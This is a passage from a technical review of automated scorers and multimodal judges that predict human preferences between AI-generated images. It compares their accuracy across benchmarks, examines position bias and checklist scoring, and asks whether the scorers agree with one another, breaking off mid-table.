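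A second experiment in that paper removed this disadvantage. Several participants judged 398 pairs of images, one from DALL-E and one from Stable Diffusion, for prompts that none of them had chosen. They agreed with one another 63.5% of the time (±4.3 points), and HPS agreed with them 61.5% of the time. The gap is smaller than the spread in the human figure, so it isn't evidence that people are better than HPS. But HPS no longer had its small lead when the people making the choices knew no more than the people predicting them.

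The results suggest that a good scorer in 2023 could predict a user's choice about as well as a stranger could. To tell whether that is the limit of what can be predicted, researchers would need to know how often users make the same choice when shown the same pair of images again.

### How the test set changes the result

A scorer's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the test set. The LAION aesthetic scorer gets 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic, which is exactly chance level for that test, but 76.8% on HPD v2. There it beats ImageReward and is nearly as accurate as one person predicting another's choices, although it never sees the prompt.

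Part of the difference comes from the pairs. HPD v2's test set mixes images from old and new generators of several types, and an aesthetic scorer can easily tell a clean picture from a badly distorted one. ImageReward's test images all come from DiffusionDB, a collection of Stable Diffusion's output, so they differ less in quality. The annotation guide probably matters too. HPD v2's raters were told to put appeal above faithfulness to the prompt, which favours a scorer that measures only appeal.

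The tie metric explains some of the rest. On Pick-a-Pic, a scorer that picks winners does better than one that always declares a tie only if it is right on more than about 58% of the pairs where the user had a preference. The tuned threshold lets a weaker scorer declare a tie every time. The aesthetic scorer's 57.4% on ImageReward's test set would fall just short of that level, so its Pick-a-Pic result is compatible with a weak ability to predict choices, which the metric would hide.

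HPS v2's accuracy drops from 83.3% on its own test set to 65.7% on ImageReward's. Nearly all of the other scorers also fall by more than 15 points between these sets, so most of the drop comes from harder pairs and less consistent labels rather than a weakness specific to HPS v2. On ImageReward's test set, HPS v2 scores slightly higher than ImageReward itself (65.1%), but the lead means little because the sampling error on each figure would be about ±1.2 points even if all 6,399 comparisons were independent. They come from only 466 prompts, so the actual error is probably larger.

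Developers also made some choices that help their own scorers. Wu and colleagues tuned HPS v2's training settings on its test set, which inflates the 83.3% figure, though probably only slightly because there are so many test pairs. Xu and colleagues took their test prompts from raters who agreed with the researchers more than the other raters did. Careful, consistent raters are easier to predict, so ImageReward might do worse on an average rater's choices. This also complicates the comparison with the 65.3% human agreement rate, which they measured on a different set of 40 prompts.

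Kirstain and colleagues were more careful to separate their training and test data. They drew 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, kept one comparison for each prompt, and split these evenly into a tuning set and a test set. No training example shares a prompt with either set. This design left only 500 pairs for testing.

The same scorer can get different results on the same test set in different papers. Zhang and colleagues re-tested the published scorers on HPD v2 in 2024 and got 72.6% for the aesthetic scorer, 70.6% for ImageReward and 73.1% for HPS, each three to five points lower than Wu and colleagues had reported. Their numbers for PickScore and HPS v2 are identical to the earlier ones. They don't explain the differences, which could come from how each team resized the images or handled ties. A gap of three or four points between two scorers in different papers therefore isn't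 good evidence that one is better.

Zhang and colleagues also show how much the question matters. For their own dataset, raters judged each pair on several qualities, so the researchers could test a scorer on the same images against different judgements:

| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment with the prompt | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP similarity | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
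| LAION aesthetic scorer | 62.9 | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 |
| ImageReward | 67.5 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 58.3 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

The aesthetic scorer's accuracy rises by 20 points when raters answer the question it was trained on. PickScore is the best of the older scorers at predicting the overall judgement, but it is worse than the aesthetic scorer on aesthetics and worse than CLIP on alignment. It does little better than chance on detail. MPS leads in every column, as one would expect from the only scorer trained on this dataset. (The published row for HPS v2 is almost identical to the one for the original HPS, which suggests a mistake, so the table leaves both out.)

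### From single pairs to whole generators

Developers who compare generators need a scorer's average over many prompts to rank the generators correctly, even if the scorer gets some pairs of images wrong. A scorer can be much better at ranking generators than at judging individual pairs, or the reverse.

Kirstain and colleagues tested this with 14,000 user preferences for images from 45 generator settings, made up of four underlying models at various guidance scales. They turned the preferences into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where each win moves points from the loser to the winner and an unexpected win moves more. They then replaced the users' choices with each scorer's choices, calculated the ratings again, and measured the correlation between the two sets:

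| Scorer | Correlation with users' Elo ratings | Accuracy on single pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore | 0.790 | 70.5% |
| HPS | 0.670 | 66.7% |
| ImageReward | 0.492 | 61.1% |
| CLIP-H similarity | 0.313 | 60.8% |

The published uncertainties, between ±0.05 and ±0.09, come from shuffling the order of the comparisons 50 times, because Elo ratings depend on that order. They don't include how much the results might vary with different users or prompts. PickScore also had an advantage because it was trained on choices that users of the same app made between images from the same family of generators.

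Differences between the two tests may explain why ImageReward got only 0.492 here but perfectly matched the human ranking of six generators in the test by Xu and colleagues. The six generators varied widely in popularity, from 74 comparisons won to 507, whereas many of the 45 settings differ only in their guidance scale. Xu and colleagues also ranked the six generators themselves, following the same rules as ImageReward's raters. They ranked only the best of ten images from each generator, while ImageReward's score was an average over all ten.

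A scorer that is often wrong about single pairs of images can still rank two generators reliably, because averaging over many prompts partly cancels its errors. Suppose people slightly prefer generator A to generator B, and an error-free scorer would give A an average lead of 0.2. If the real scorer's error in that lead has a standard deviation of 1 on each prompt, it puts A ahead on a single prompt only 58% of the time. Over 100 prompts, the standard deviation of the average error shrinks to 1/√100, or 0.1. The lead of 0.2 is twice that, so the scorer puts A ahead about 98% of the time.

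Averaging over more prompts only helps if the scorer's errors are unrelated to which generator made the image. Suppose the scorer also gives B's images an extra 0.3 because it overrates their vivid colours. This turns A's expected lead of 0.2 into a deficit of 0.1, however many prompts there are. Adding prompts then makes the scorer more likely to wrongly put B first, from 84% of the time with 100 prompts to 99.9% with 1,000.

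A scorer's bias cancels out when it affects both generators equally, so the harmful biases concern things that vary between generators, such as colour, sharpness or house style. CLIP-H's errors may be more closely tied to the generator than ImageReward's, which could explain why the two have nearly the same accuracy on single pairs but different correlations with the Elo ratings. With 500 pairs and 45 settings, this contrast is only suggestive.

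If a test set includes generators of very unequal quality, a scorer can reach high pairwise accuracy mainly by recognising which images come from the better generator. It may still be poor at choosing between two images from the same generator, which is what best-of-N selection requires. HPS v2's 83.3% accuracy doesn't rule this out, because that average includes generator pairs on which the scorer was right almost every time.

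In the Elo test, guidance is the most likely source of a shared bias. Users of the Pick-a-Pic app usually preferred Stable Diffusion XL's images at a guidance scale of 9 to those at 3, so a scorer that rewarded only vivid colour would have ranked many of the settings correctly. The same scorer would rank images wrongly at much higher scales, where vivid colour comes with visible flaws.

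## Do the scorers still work on newer images, and do general multimodal models judge better?

On difficult pairs of images from recent generators, scorers from 2023 pick the image people prefer only 54% to 59% of the time. The best general-purpose multimodal models reach about 75% on the same pairs when a developer gives them the prompt and both images and asks which image is better. But their answers often change when the two images swap places, and on another large test set a specialised scorer does as well as they do.

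### Why a scorer ages

HPS v2 was trained on images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and older generators. When one image in a pair has a melted face, a scorer can rank the pair correctly just by penalising melted faces. When neither image has such a fault, that penalty doesn't affect the ranking, which then depends on finer qualities, such as lighting or the shape of a hand, that had little influence on the loss during training.

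Ma and colleagues found signs that older scorers work less well on newer images. When they ranked generators, HPS v2 gave identical scores to three of the best, Playground v2.5, Infinity and Flux-dev, and PickScore ranked mid-level generators less reliably. Both scorers were also much less accurate at picking the preferred image in a pair on the test set of HPDv3, the newer dataset used to train HPSv3, than on that of HPD v2. PickScore's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 65.6%, and HPS v2's from 83.3% to 65.3%.

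Newer training data alone doesn't fix this. The version of HPSv3 with a CLIP backbone reached 63.5% on HPDv3, slightly less than PickScore and HPS v2, which were trained on older images. The versions built on Qwen2-VL reached 66.3% with two billion parameters and 76.9% with seven billion.

### What the encoders never receive

CLIP-H, the backbone of HPS v2 and PickScore, accepts images of 224 × 224 pixels and texts of up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many current generators produce images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Shrinking such an image to fit divides each side by about 4.6, so each new pixel replaces about 21 old ones. A letter 20 pixels tall shrinks to about 4 pixels, too small to read, and a finger 12 pixels wide shrinks to less than 3.

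The encoder then divides the small image into 256 squares of 14 × 14 pixels, each covering 64 × 64 pixels of the original. A face in a crowd can fit inside one square. The scorer may still detect the face, but it can barely distinguish a correct street sign of that size from a misspelt one. HPSv3 resizes images to 448 pixels, so each pixel represents about five original pixels, which preserves larger lettering but not the finest details.

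Long prompts lose even more, because the software cuts off everything past the 77-token limit. Two of those tokens mark the start and end of the text, and the other 75 hold roughly 58 English words at about 1.3 tokens per word. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 310 difficult prompts from real users, averaging about 430 words. HPS v2 would receive about the first 13% of a prompt that long.

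PickScore depends on the prompt only through its embedding, which is the same with or without the missing words. If those words ask for a red boat, an image with the boat gets no credit for including it, though it may still score higher because it looks better.

### Do scorers penalise detail?

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, propose another reason why older scorers fail. They argue that scorers based on CLIP and BLIP give lower scores to richly detailed images because a short prompt can't describe everything in them. They divide the information in an image *v* into a part it shares with the prompt *t* and a part the prompt leaves out:

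$$I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)$$

They then approximate CLIP's similarity score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and the image contains 9, including all 4 from the prompt. The score is then 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. If extra detail raises the image's total to 16, the score falls to 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.5, although the image still shows everything in the prompt. The formula is only a heuristic, since CLIP computes the cosine between two embeddings.

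To test the idea, Ba and colleagues took 360,000 prompts from the second version of Pick-a-Pic and had language models make them more elaborate. They gave the new prompts to recent generators and added each resulting image to a pair that a user had already judged. Each trio had a rejected image, a chosen image and a detailed one. The table shows the percentage of trios that each scorer ranked in that order.

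| Scorer | Chosen above rejected | Detailed above chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP similarity | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| LAION aesthetic scorer | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| HPS v2 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| ICT-HP (new) | 66.4 | 100 |

The last column rests on Ba and colleagues' assumption that the detailed image was the best of each trio, so it doesn't measure agreement with people. Even if the detailed image was always best, PickScore and HPS v2 can't have a strong general bias against such images, because they ranked it above the chosen image in nearly three-quarters of cases. The claim of such a bias fits CLIP similarity and ImageReward better.

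The detailed images also came from newer generators, so they may be better in other ways. A second comparison avoids this problem by using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo for both the basic and the elaborate prompts. The elaborate prompts lowered the average ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914 and the average PickScore from 22.034 to 22.012. By the logistic formula, the average PickScore gap of 0.022 corresponds to a preference of 50.5% to 49.5%, so the added detail had almost no effect on PickScore on average. That is a fault if users want the detail, but someone who asked for a plain icon may not want it.

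The study's remedy consists of two new scores. The image-contained-text (ICT) score measures how fully the image shows what the prompt says. For an ordinary image, the training target is

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{CLIP}(v,t)}{\theta},\,1\right)$$

where θ is a threshold. Above the threshold the target stays at 1, so small changes in similarity no longer matter. Every detailed image gets a target of 1 automatically. The high-preference (HP) score ignores the prompt and learns to rank the detailed image first and the rejected one last. ICT-HP multiplies the two.

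ICT-HP averages 88.8% accuracy across the three comparisons within a trio, against 79.0% for PickScore. Its whole lead comes from the comparisons that include a detailed image, all of which it gets right. A model could get these right by learning to recognise the look of newer generators. On pairs that a user had judged, PickScore is more accurate by 8.4 points, even though ICT-HP was also trained on such pairs.

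The better evidence for the HP score comes from human judgments. Ba and colleagues used the score to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and ten annotators compared the retrained generator's images with the original's on 300 prompts. The annotators preferred the retrained generator's 70.9% of the time, so people seem to like some of what the HP score rewards.

### Accuracy on recent images

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested scorers and multimodal judges on 1,000 pairs of images from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Three professional annotators judged each pair. The table gives these results and Ma and colleagues' results for the scorers on HPDv3. The remaining figures come from *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which tested newer judges on both datasets.

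| Scorer or judge | Multimodal RewardBench 2 (%) | HPDv3 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP similarity | 51.0 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | 54.0 | 58.6 |
| HPS v2 | 54.7 | 65.3 |
| PickScore | 58.6 | 65.6 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | 76.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Thinking | 66.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1 | 76.6 |

With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error in the first column is about ±3 points, so HPS v2 and ImageReward are only just distinguishable from chance, and HPSv3's lead over PickScore could be luck. The lead of GPT-5 and the Gemini models over all the older scorers is much too large to be sampling error.

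However, not all general multimodal models judge well. GPT-4o does about as well as PickScore, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, gets 50.4%, about the same as guessing. UnifiedReward, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further on preferences, gets 59.8%. UnifiedReward-Thinking, a later version that reasons in words before it decides, scores six points higher.

The annotators agreed with each other on 95.3% of the pairs, but Hu and colleagues' selection process favored pairs that are hard for models and easy for people, so the judges look worse next to people than they would on ordinary images. Nine multimodal models first judged each candidate pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. After the human judging, they also removed pairs with strong disagreement or no clear preference, which left about half of the annotated pairs.

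Suppose a judge is right on 95% of the easy pairs and 75% of the others. If 40% of ordinary pairs are easy, its accuracy on ordinary pairs is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75%, or 83%.

HPS v2's accuracy drops from 83.3% on its own test set to 54.7% on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, and the age of the images is not the only reason. The benchmark's pairs are also harder, and its annotators had different instructions. HPS v2's raters had to prioritize an image's appeal over its faithfulness to the prompt. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*'s annotators first rated each image's faithfulness to the prompt, its overall quality and the correctness of any text in it, and then gave an overall preference, according to the paper's supplement. Hu and colleagues offer the shift to newer images only as a plausible explanation.

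The judges are also less accurate when both images come from the same generator, as in best-of-N selection. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For GPT-5, the figures were 75.6% and 66.8%.

### HPSv3's home advantage

HPSv3 leads PickScore by 11.3 points on HPDv3 but by only 1.6 on Multimodal RewardBench 2. HPDv3's training and test pairs come from the same project, with the same rater pool, instructions and mix of generators. HPSv3 could therefore have learned conventions specific to those raters, such as how much a missing object counts against a beautiful image. A general model lacks this advantage, which makes Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-tie with HPSv3 on HPDv3 more impressive. The successor *HPSv3++* reaches 86.7% on HPDv3, but a higher score on that test alone doesn't show that a scorer predicts other raters' preferences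 any better.

Training on data similar to the test set doesn't fully explain HPSv3's accuracy, because the CLIP version had the same advantage and did no better than the older scorers. Its accuracy seems to depend on both the training data and a backbone large enough to learn from it.

### Verdicts and rubrics

The simplest way to use a multimodal judge is to give it the prompt, both images and instructions, and ask it to judge between them. The criteria are in the instructions, so a developer can change them without retraining the model. *Omni-Reward* includes a benchmark for this use, with criteria written in free-form text.

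*Auto-Rubric as Reward* generates a rubric, a more detailed set of criteria, from examples of human choices. A multimodal model sees a prompt, two images and the person's choice, and writes criteria that could explain the choice. In a separate step, the model checks whether applying these criteria leads to the same choice. If not, it revises them up to five times and discards them if they still fail. A language model then merges the remaining criteria into a single list, which the judge receives with every new pair. The judge still gives one overall verdict rather than adding up points.

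Rubrics raised GPT-5's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 70.5% to 74.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 75.1% to 78.9%. On HPDv3, Gemini improved by only 1.7 points, to 78.3%.

Direct verdicts have a serious weakness, which is that they depend on the order of the images. On HPDv3, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91.7% of the time with the images in their original order but only 61.5% of the time after a swap. The 76.6% in the table is the average. GPT-5 dropped from 88.7% to 56.1%. Let *b* be the share of pairs that a judge gets right only in the original order, and *c* the share it gets right only after the swap. Pairs it gets right both times count equally towards both accuracies, so for Gemini

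$$b - c = 91.7\% - 61.5\% = 30.2\%$$

The judge must therefore have changed its choice on at least 30.2% of the pairs just because the order of the images changed. Scorers such as PickScore don't have this problem because they score each image separately.

A developer can make some use of the inconsistency by asking the model twice and treating a changed verdict as "don't know". In the best case for Gemini, where *c* is zero, it would answer consistently on 69.8% of pairs and be right on 88% of those.

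Rubrics alone reduced Gemini's gap between the two orders only from 30.2 to 27.8 points. When the researchers also gave the model examples of human choices from the benchmark's training data, with reasons, the gap shrank to 8.9 points and average accuracy on HPDv3 rose to 90.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, reached 85.0% the same way, well above HPSv3, without any change to its weights. These judges now had the advantage of seeing the benchmark's own data too, and the size of the gain suggests that much of their earlier shortfall came from not knowing how these particular raters choose.

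### What judges find hard to see

Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare images from 14 open generators, both overall and on six separate qualities. They then gave the same pairs to multimodal models. On the overall rating, PickScore's correlation with people was 0.498 and GPT-4o's was 0.461, so the two were again about level. GPT-4o's correlations on the separate qualities were:

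| Quality | Correlation with people |
| --- | --- |
| Requested objects present | 0.501 |
| Composition | 0.467 |
| Anatomy | 0.398 |
| Aesthetics | 0.376 |
| Artefacts | 0.349 |
| Style | 0.337 |

GPT-4o did best at checking for the requested objects, but this was the only quality that had little relation to people's overall ratings. The low figures for style and artefacts may be partly due to the human data. Only one person rated each pair, and raters often marked these two qualities as not relevant, so the ratings were fewer and noisier.

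Parthasarathy and colleagues also ran tests with known answers. For anatomy, they rendered 3D human bodies and bent the joints of half of them into impossible positions. A human evaluator classified 78.2% correctly, while GPT-4o got 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, about the same as guessing. The models often mistook energetic poses, such as kicking a football, for impossible ones. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles, but their final answers were no more accurate. In a test of whether two objects were positioned correctly relative to each other, the human scored 99% and GPT-4o 75.2%.

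All of these judges date from 2024. Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-4o by 14 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2, so the exact figures are out of date. But overall accuracy doesn't show whether newer models have also caught up on anatomy and style.

### Checklists and prompt faithfulness

A judge can check whether an image follows its prompt by working through a list of questions. For *Arena-T2I Hard*, Gemini 3 Pro splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 30 on average, and records which depend on others. For example, "Is the boat red?" depends on "Is there a boat?" A second model then answers the questions using the image. If it answers that there is no boat, every question about the boat also counts as no, so the image gets no credit for the colour of some other object. The score is the share of questions answered yes.

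Under this rule, a missing object lowers the score more than a wrong detail does. If a prompt asks for a boat and gives four details about it, an image without the boat loses five points out of 30, while one with a boat of the wrong colour loses one. The score doesn't measure whether the image is attractive. But unlike a pairwise verdict, it doesn't depend on the order of two images, and it shows which requests the generator missed.

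Ban, Xie and colleagues scored 11 leading generators and compared the scores with the generators' rankings on Arena's public leaderboard. The table shows six of the generators.

| Generator | Share of questions answered yes | Place on the public leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.796 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 29 |
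| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 15 |
| Ideogram V3 | 0.523 | 42 |

Recraft V4 and Hunyuan Image 3.0 show that a generator's popularity doesn't always match its faithfulness. Ban, Xie and colleagues call the public ranking a weak proxy for faithfulness. That seems a little strong, because the rank correlation across all 11 generators works out to about 0.65, and the three most faithful generators are also the three most popular. The ranking is a reasonable first guess about faithfulness but can be badly wrong about a particular generator. Older tests with shorter prompts barely separate these generators. On DPG-Bench, for example, ten of the 11 score between 0.947 and 0.970.

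The judge makes mistakes too. Gemini 3 Flash, the model that scored the leaderboard, agreed with a human annotator on 93.0% of 1,810 questions about 100 other images. At that rate it would get about two questions wrong on a 30-question checklist, so the 0.006 gap between the top two generators means little.

A Google generator won a test in which Google models also wrote the questions and judged the answers. When GPT-5.4 wrote the questions instead, every score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but no generator moved more than one place in the ranking. This largely rules out a bias in the questions. But Gemini 3 Flash still answered them, and it could favour images from Google's generators.

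### Cost

Comparing images in pairs takes a lot of compute. To choose the best of eight, Hu and colleagues ran knockout tournaments, which take seven comparisons, or 14 calls to a large model if each pair is shown in both orders. PickScore needs only eight passes through a much smaller network. The extra compute can be worthwhile. When GPT-5 chose the images, the generator FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench, a test of prompt-following, rose from 73% to 79%. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one improved the GPT and Gemini models by only about one point, and the Qwen3-VL models not at all.

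A checklist doesn't need a separate call for each question. Ban, Xie and colleagues found that asking all of an image's questions in one call was slightly more accurate than asking them one at a time. For training, where a judge has to score a constant stream of new images, they still chose the open model Qwen3.5-27B over Gemini 3 Flash because it was easier to run at that scale, though about one point less accurate.

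## Do the scorers agree with one another?

In one test on pairs of images made from the same prompt, PickScore and HPS v2 gave the same image the higher score about two-thirds of the time. ImageReward agreed with either of them only slightly more often than chance. Developers often train a generator on one scorer and cite gains on the others as evidence that the images improved. The strength of that evidence depends on why the scorers agree.

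### What agreement can show

Suppose two scorers match a person's choice with probabilities *a* and *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement is

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

For accuracies of 0.70 and 0.65 this is 0.455 + 0.105, or 56%. Two fairly accurate scorers would therefore disagree on 44% of pairs.

If the measured agreement *A* is higher than that, the share of pairs on which both scorers are wrong must be higher too. It equals

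$$\frac{A - (a + b - 1)}{2}$$

With the same accuracies and 68% agreement, both scorers would be wrong on 16.5% of pairs, compared with 10.5% if their errors were independent.

The extra agreement may come from easy pairs. Suppose the two scorers are right on 90% and 80% of the easy half of a test set, guess on the other half, and make independent errors within each half. Their overall accuracies are still 70% and 65%, but they agree on 62% of pairs.

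Two scorers can also share an "error" without misjudging quality. When someone picks the image that most people would reject, two scorers that follow the majority are both counted as wrong. If 70% of people prefer one image in every pair, two scorers that always choose that image would agree 100% of the time, but each would be only 70% accurate.

### How often they agree

*Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (Kim and Mills, 2026) has the best within-prompt figures. Kim and Mills trained small networks to predict HPS v2's score from the prompt and the starting noise. For each of 100 prompts, they used the networks to pick starting noise with a high predicted score, and Stable Diffusion XL generated an image from it. They then counted how often each of four scorers rated this image above the generator's ordinary one.

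Their counts for the most successful network also show how often two scores moved in the same direction. The last column applies the formula above to the share of prompts on which each score rose.

| Scorers | Both rose (%) | Same direction (%) | Expected if unrelated (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPS v2 and PickScore | 41 | 68 | 51 |
| HPS v2 and HPSv3 | 43 | 67 | 52 |
| HPSv3 and PickScore | 42 | 67 | 51 |
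| HPS v2 and ImageReward | 30 | 59 | 49 |
| PickScore and ImageReward | 27 | 55 | 49 |
| HPSv3 and ImageReward | 29 | 54 | 48 |

With 100 prompts, the sampling error on each agreement figure is nearly ±10 points. The first three pairs clearly agree more often than chance, but the evidence for the pairs with ImageReward is weak. All four scores rose together on only 16 prompts.

Kim and Mills conclude that HPS v2 and PickScore are better targets than ImageReward because gains on them carry over more often. But a scorer that disagrees with the others could still be right, and neither agreement nor disagreement was a reliable sign of accuracy. For the prompt "Four dogs on the street", two of the networks led to images with four dogs, and both HPS versions ranked these highest. ImageReward ranked one of them last, and PickScore's top-ranked image had only three dogs.

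Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, calculated correlations on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has about a million pairs:

| | Human choice | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIP similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore | 0.26 | | | |
| HPS v2 | 0.10 | 0.47 | | |
| CLIP similarity | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.43 | |
| LAION aesthetic scorer | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.11 | −0.07 |

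Jang and colleagues conclude from the low figures in the first column that no scorer is a strong substitute for human preference. But the figures seem too low to be explained that way. Ba and colleagues found that HPS v2 picked the user's choice in 67% of pairs from the same dataset. If we reduce each pair to a winner and a loser, 67% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 2 × 0.67 − 1 = 0.34, rather than 0.10.

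This is probably because the matrix uses raw scores from many prompts, although Jang and colleagues don't specify this. Raw scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt, while every pair has exactly one winner, so this variation weakens the correlation with human choices. It could also inflate the correlations between scorers if they all give higher scores to the same prompts. The correlation of 0.47 between PickScore and HPS v2 therefore doesn't measure how often they give the same image in a pair the higher score.

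Jang and colleagues also compared images made from the same prompt, and only about 18% of pairs had no conflict between the human choice and the four scorers. If the scorers erred independently, the expected share would be 16%, the product of the four accuracies that Ba and colleagues measured. The four scorers therefore show little sign of agreeing more often than independent scorers would, though this result depends on how Jang and colleagues treated near-ties.

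A third design mixes prompts and generators. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic metrics with human scores for images from six generation methods, on prompts that test whether a generator can combine objects and attributes correctly. These are some of the rank correlations with the human scores. HPS here is the first version, and VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt.

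| Metric | Colour | Texture | 2D position | Number of objects | Complex prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| PickScore | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| LAION aesthetic scorer | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

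ImageReward beats PickScore on every type of prompt, although PickScore does better on Pick-a-Pic's test set. This is further evidence against assuming ImageReward is wrong whenever it disagrees with the other scorers. But the scorers' correlations with people tell us little about their correlations with each other. On colour, ImageReward has a correlation of 0.58 with people and PickScore 0.26, so their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.63 to 0.94.

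### Where agreement and disagreement come from

PickScore and HPS v2 both started from the same CLIP-H model, which may be why their scores still correlate with CLIP similarity at more than 0.4. But a shared origin doesn't guarantee agreement. The LAION predictor's scores are almost unrelated to CLIP similarity, even though it also takes a CLIP embedding as input. Scorers built on the same encoder are more likely to miss the same details, those its embedding leaves out, than to give similar scores.

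The scorers' training data also overlaps. HPS v2 and ImageReward share a source of prompts, and most of the scorers were trained on images from Stable Diffusion. HPSv3 has a different backbone, but it reuses the older scorers' training pairs, which may help explain why it agrees with PickScore as often as HPS v2 does.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the raters' instructions. HPS v2's raters had to put appeal ahead of matching the prompt, while Pick-a-Pic's users judged as they liked. *Position* (2025), which argues that training for a universal aesthetic narrows artistic expression, tested scorers on prompts that ask for unattractive images. PickScore identified the image that followed the prompt in 85.1% of pairs, ImageReward in 76.2% and HPS v2.1 in only 56.5%. PickScore and HPS v2.1 therefore disagreed on at least 28.6% of the pairs, the difference between their accuracies.

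### Do gains on one scorer carry over to others?

Papers usually report several scorers together. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) reports PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2 and the LAION aesthetic score, three of which are built on CLIP. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with several methods, stops each at a score of about 6, and compares the results on other metrics. Its own method ranks first or second on all of them, from which the paper concludes that the method avoids overfitting to the training score. Stopping every method at the same score makes the comparison fairer, but the conclusion still depends on whether the other metrics can detect such overfitting.

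Choosing images by one scorer can lower a second scorer's ratings, even when choosing by the second barely changes the first's. *TTS-VAR* (2025) used scorers to choose among partly generated images. Choosing by aesthetic score lowered the average ImageReward score from 1.25 to 1.12, and slightly lowered both the HPS v2 score and the score on a test of whether the requested objects were present and correct. Choosing by ImageReward raised all three and left the aesthetic score almost unchanged. With two candidates, it raised the HPS v2 score more than choosing by HPS v2 did.

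Rewriting prompts produces a similar split. In *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025), two prompt rewriters trained mainly for aesthetics improved ImageReward scores somewhat but did little for scores on a question-based test of prompt faithfulness. A rewriter optimised for that test improved the other scores only marginally or not at all.

When training on one scorer also raises the scores given by others, the choice of training scorer can have little to do with it. Jang and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the winning image of each pair more likely and the losing one less likely. They used Pick-a-Pic images but picked the winners with a different scorer each time. The table shows how often each scorer in the top row scored the retrained generator's image higher than the original's.

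| Winners chosen by | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward | MPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore | 72.6 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |
| HPS v2 | 69.8 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 59.5 | 65.9 |
| LAION aesthetic scorer | 69.8 | 66.4 | 66.3 | 59.5 | 66.0 |
| CLIP similarity | 69.3 | 67.7 | 62.4 | 58.9 | 63.2 |

The rows are very similar. Labels from the aesthetic scorer raised PickScore as much as labels from HPS v2 did, even though the aesthetic scorer and PickScore are nearly uncorrelated. Something common to all four runs probably caused much of the gain. One possible cause is the images, some of which came from better generators than Stable Diffusion 1.5. A run with randomly chosen winners would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

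### Training with each scorer and testing with all

Two studies of inpainting, in which a model fills in a masked part of an image, do include that control. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. Each model made 16 versions of every masked image, a scorer picked the best and the worst, and the model trained on these pairs by DPO. All the images came from the model itself, so only the scorer's choices could push it in a consistent direction. The researchers repeated this with nine scorers and judged every result with all nine and with GPT-4, which rated appeal, coherence and fit to the prompt out of 100.

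The table shows changes from the original BrushNet on one of the two benchmarks. The columns have different units, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Trained on | PickScore | HPS v2 | HPSv3 | Aesthetic | ImageReward | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore | +0.121 | −0.187 | +0.001 | +0.029 | +0.176 | +3.34 |
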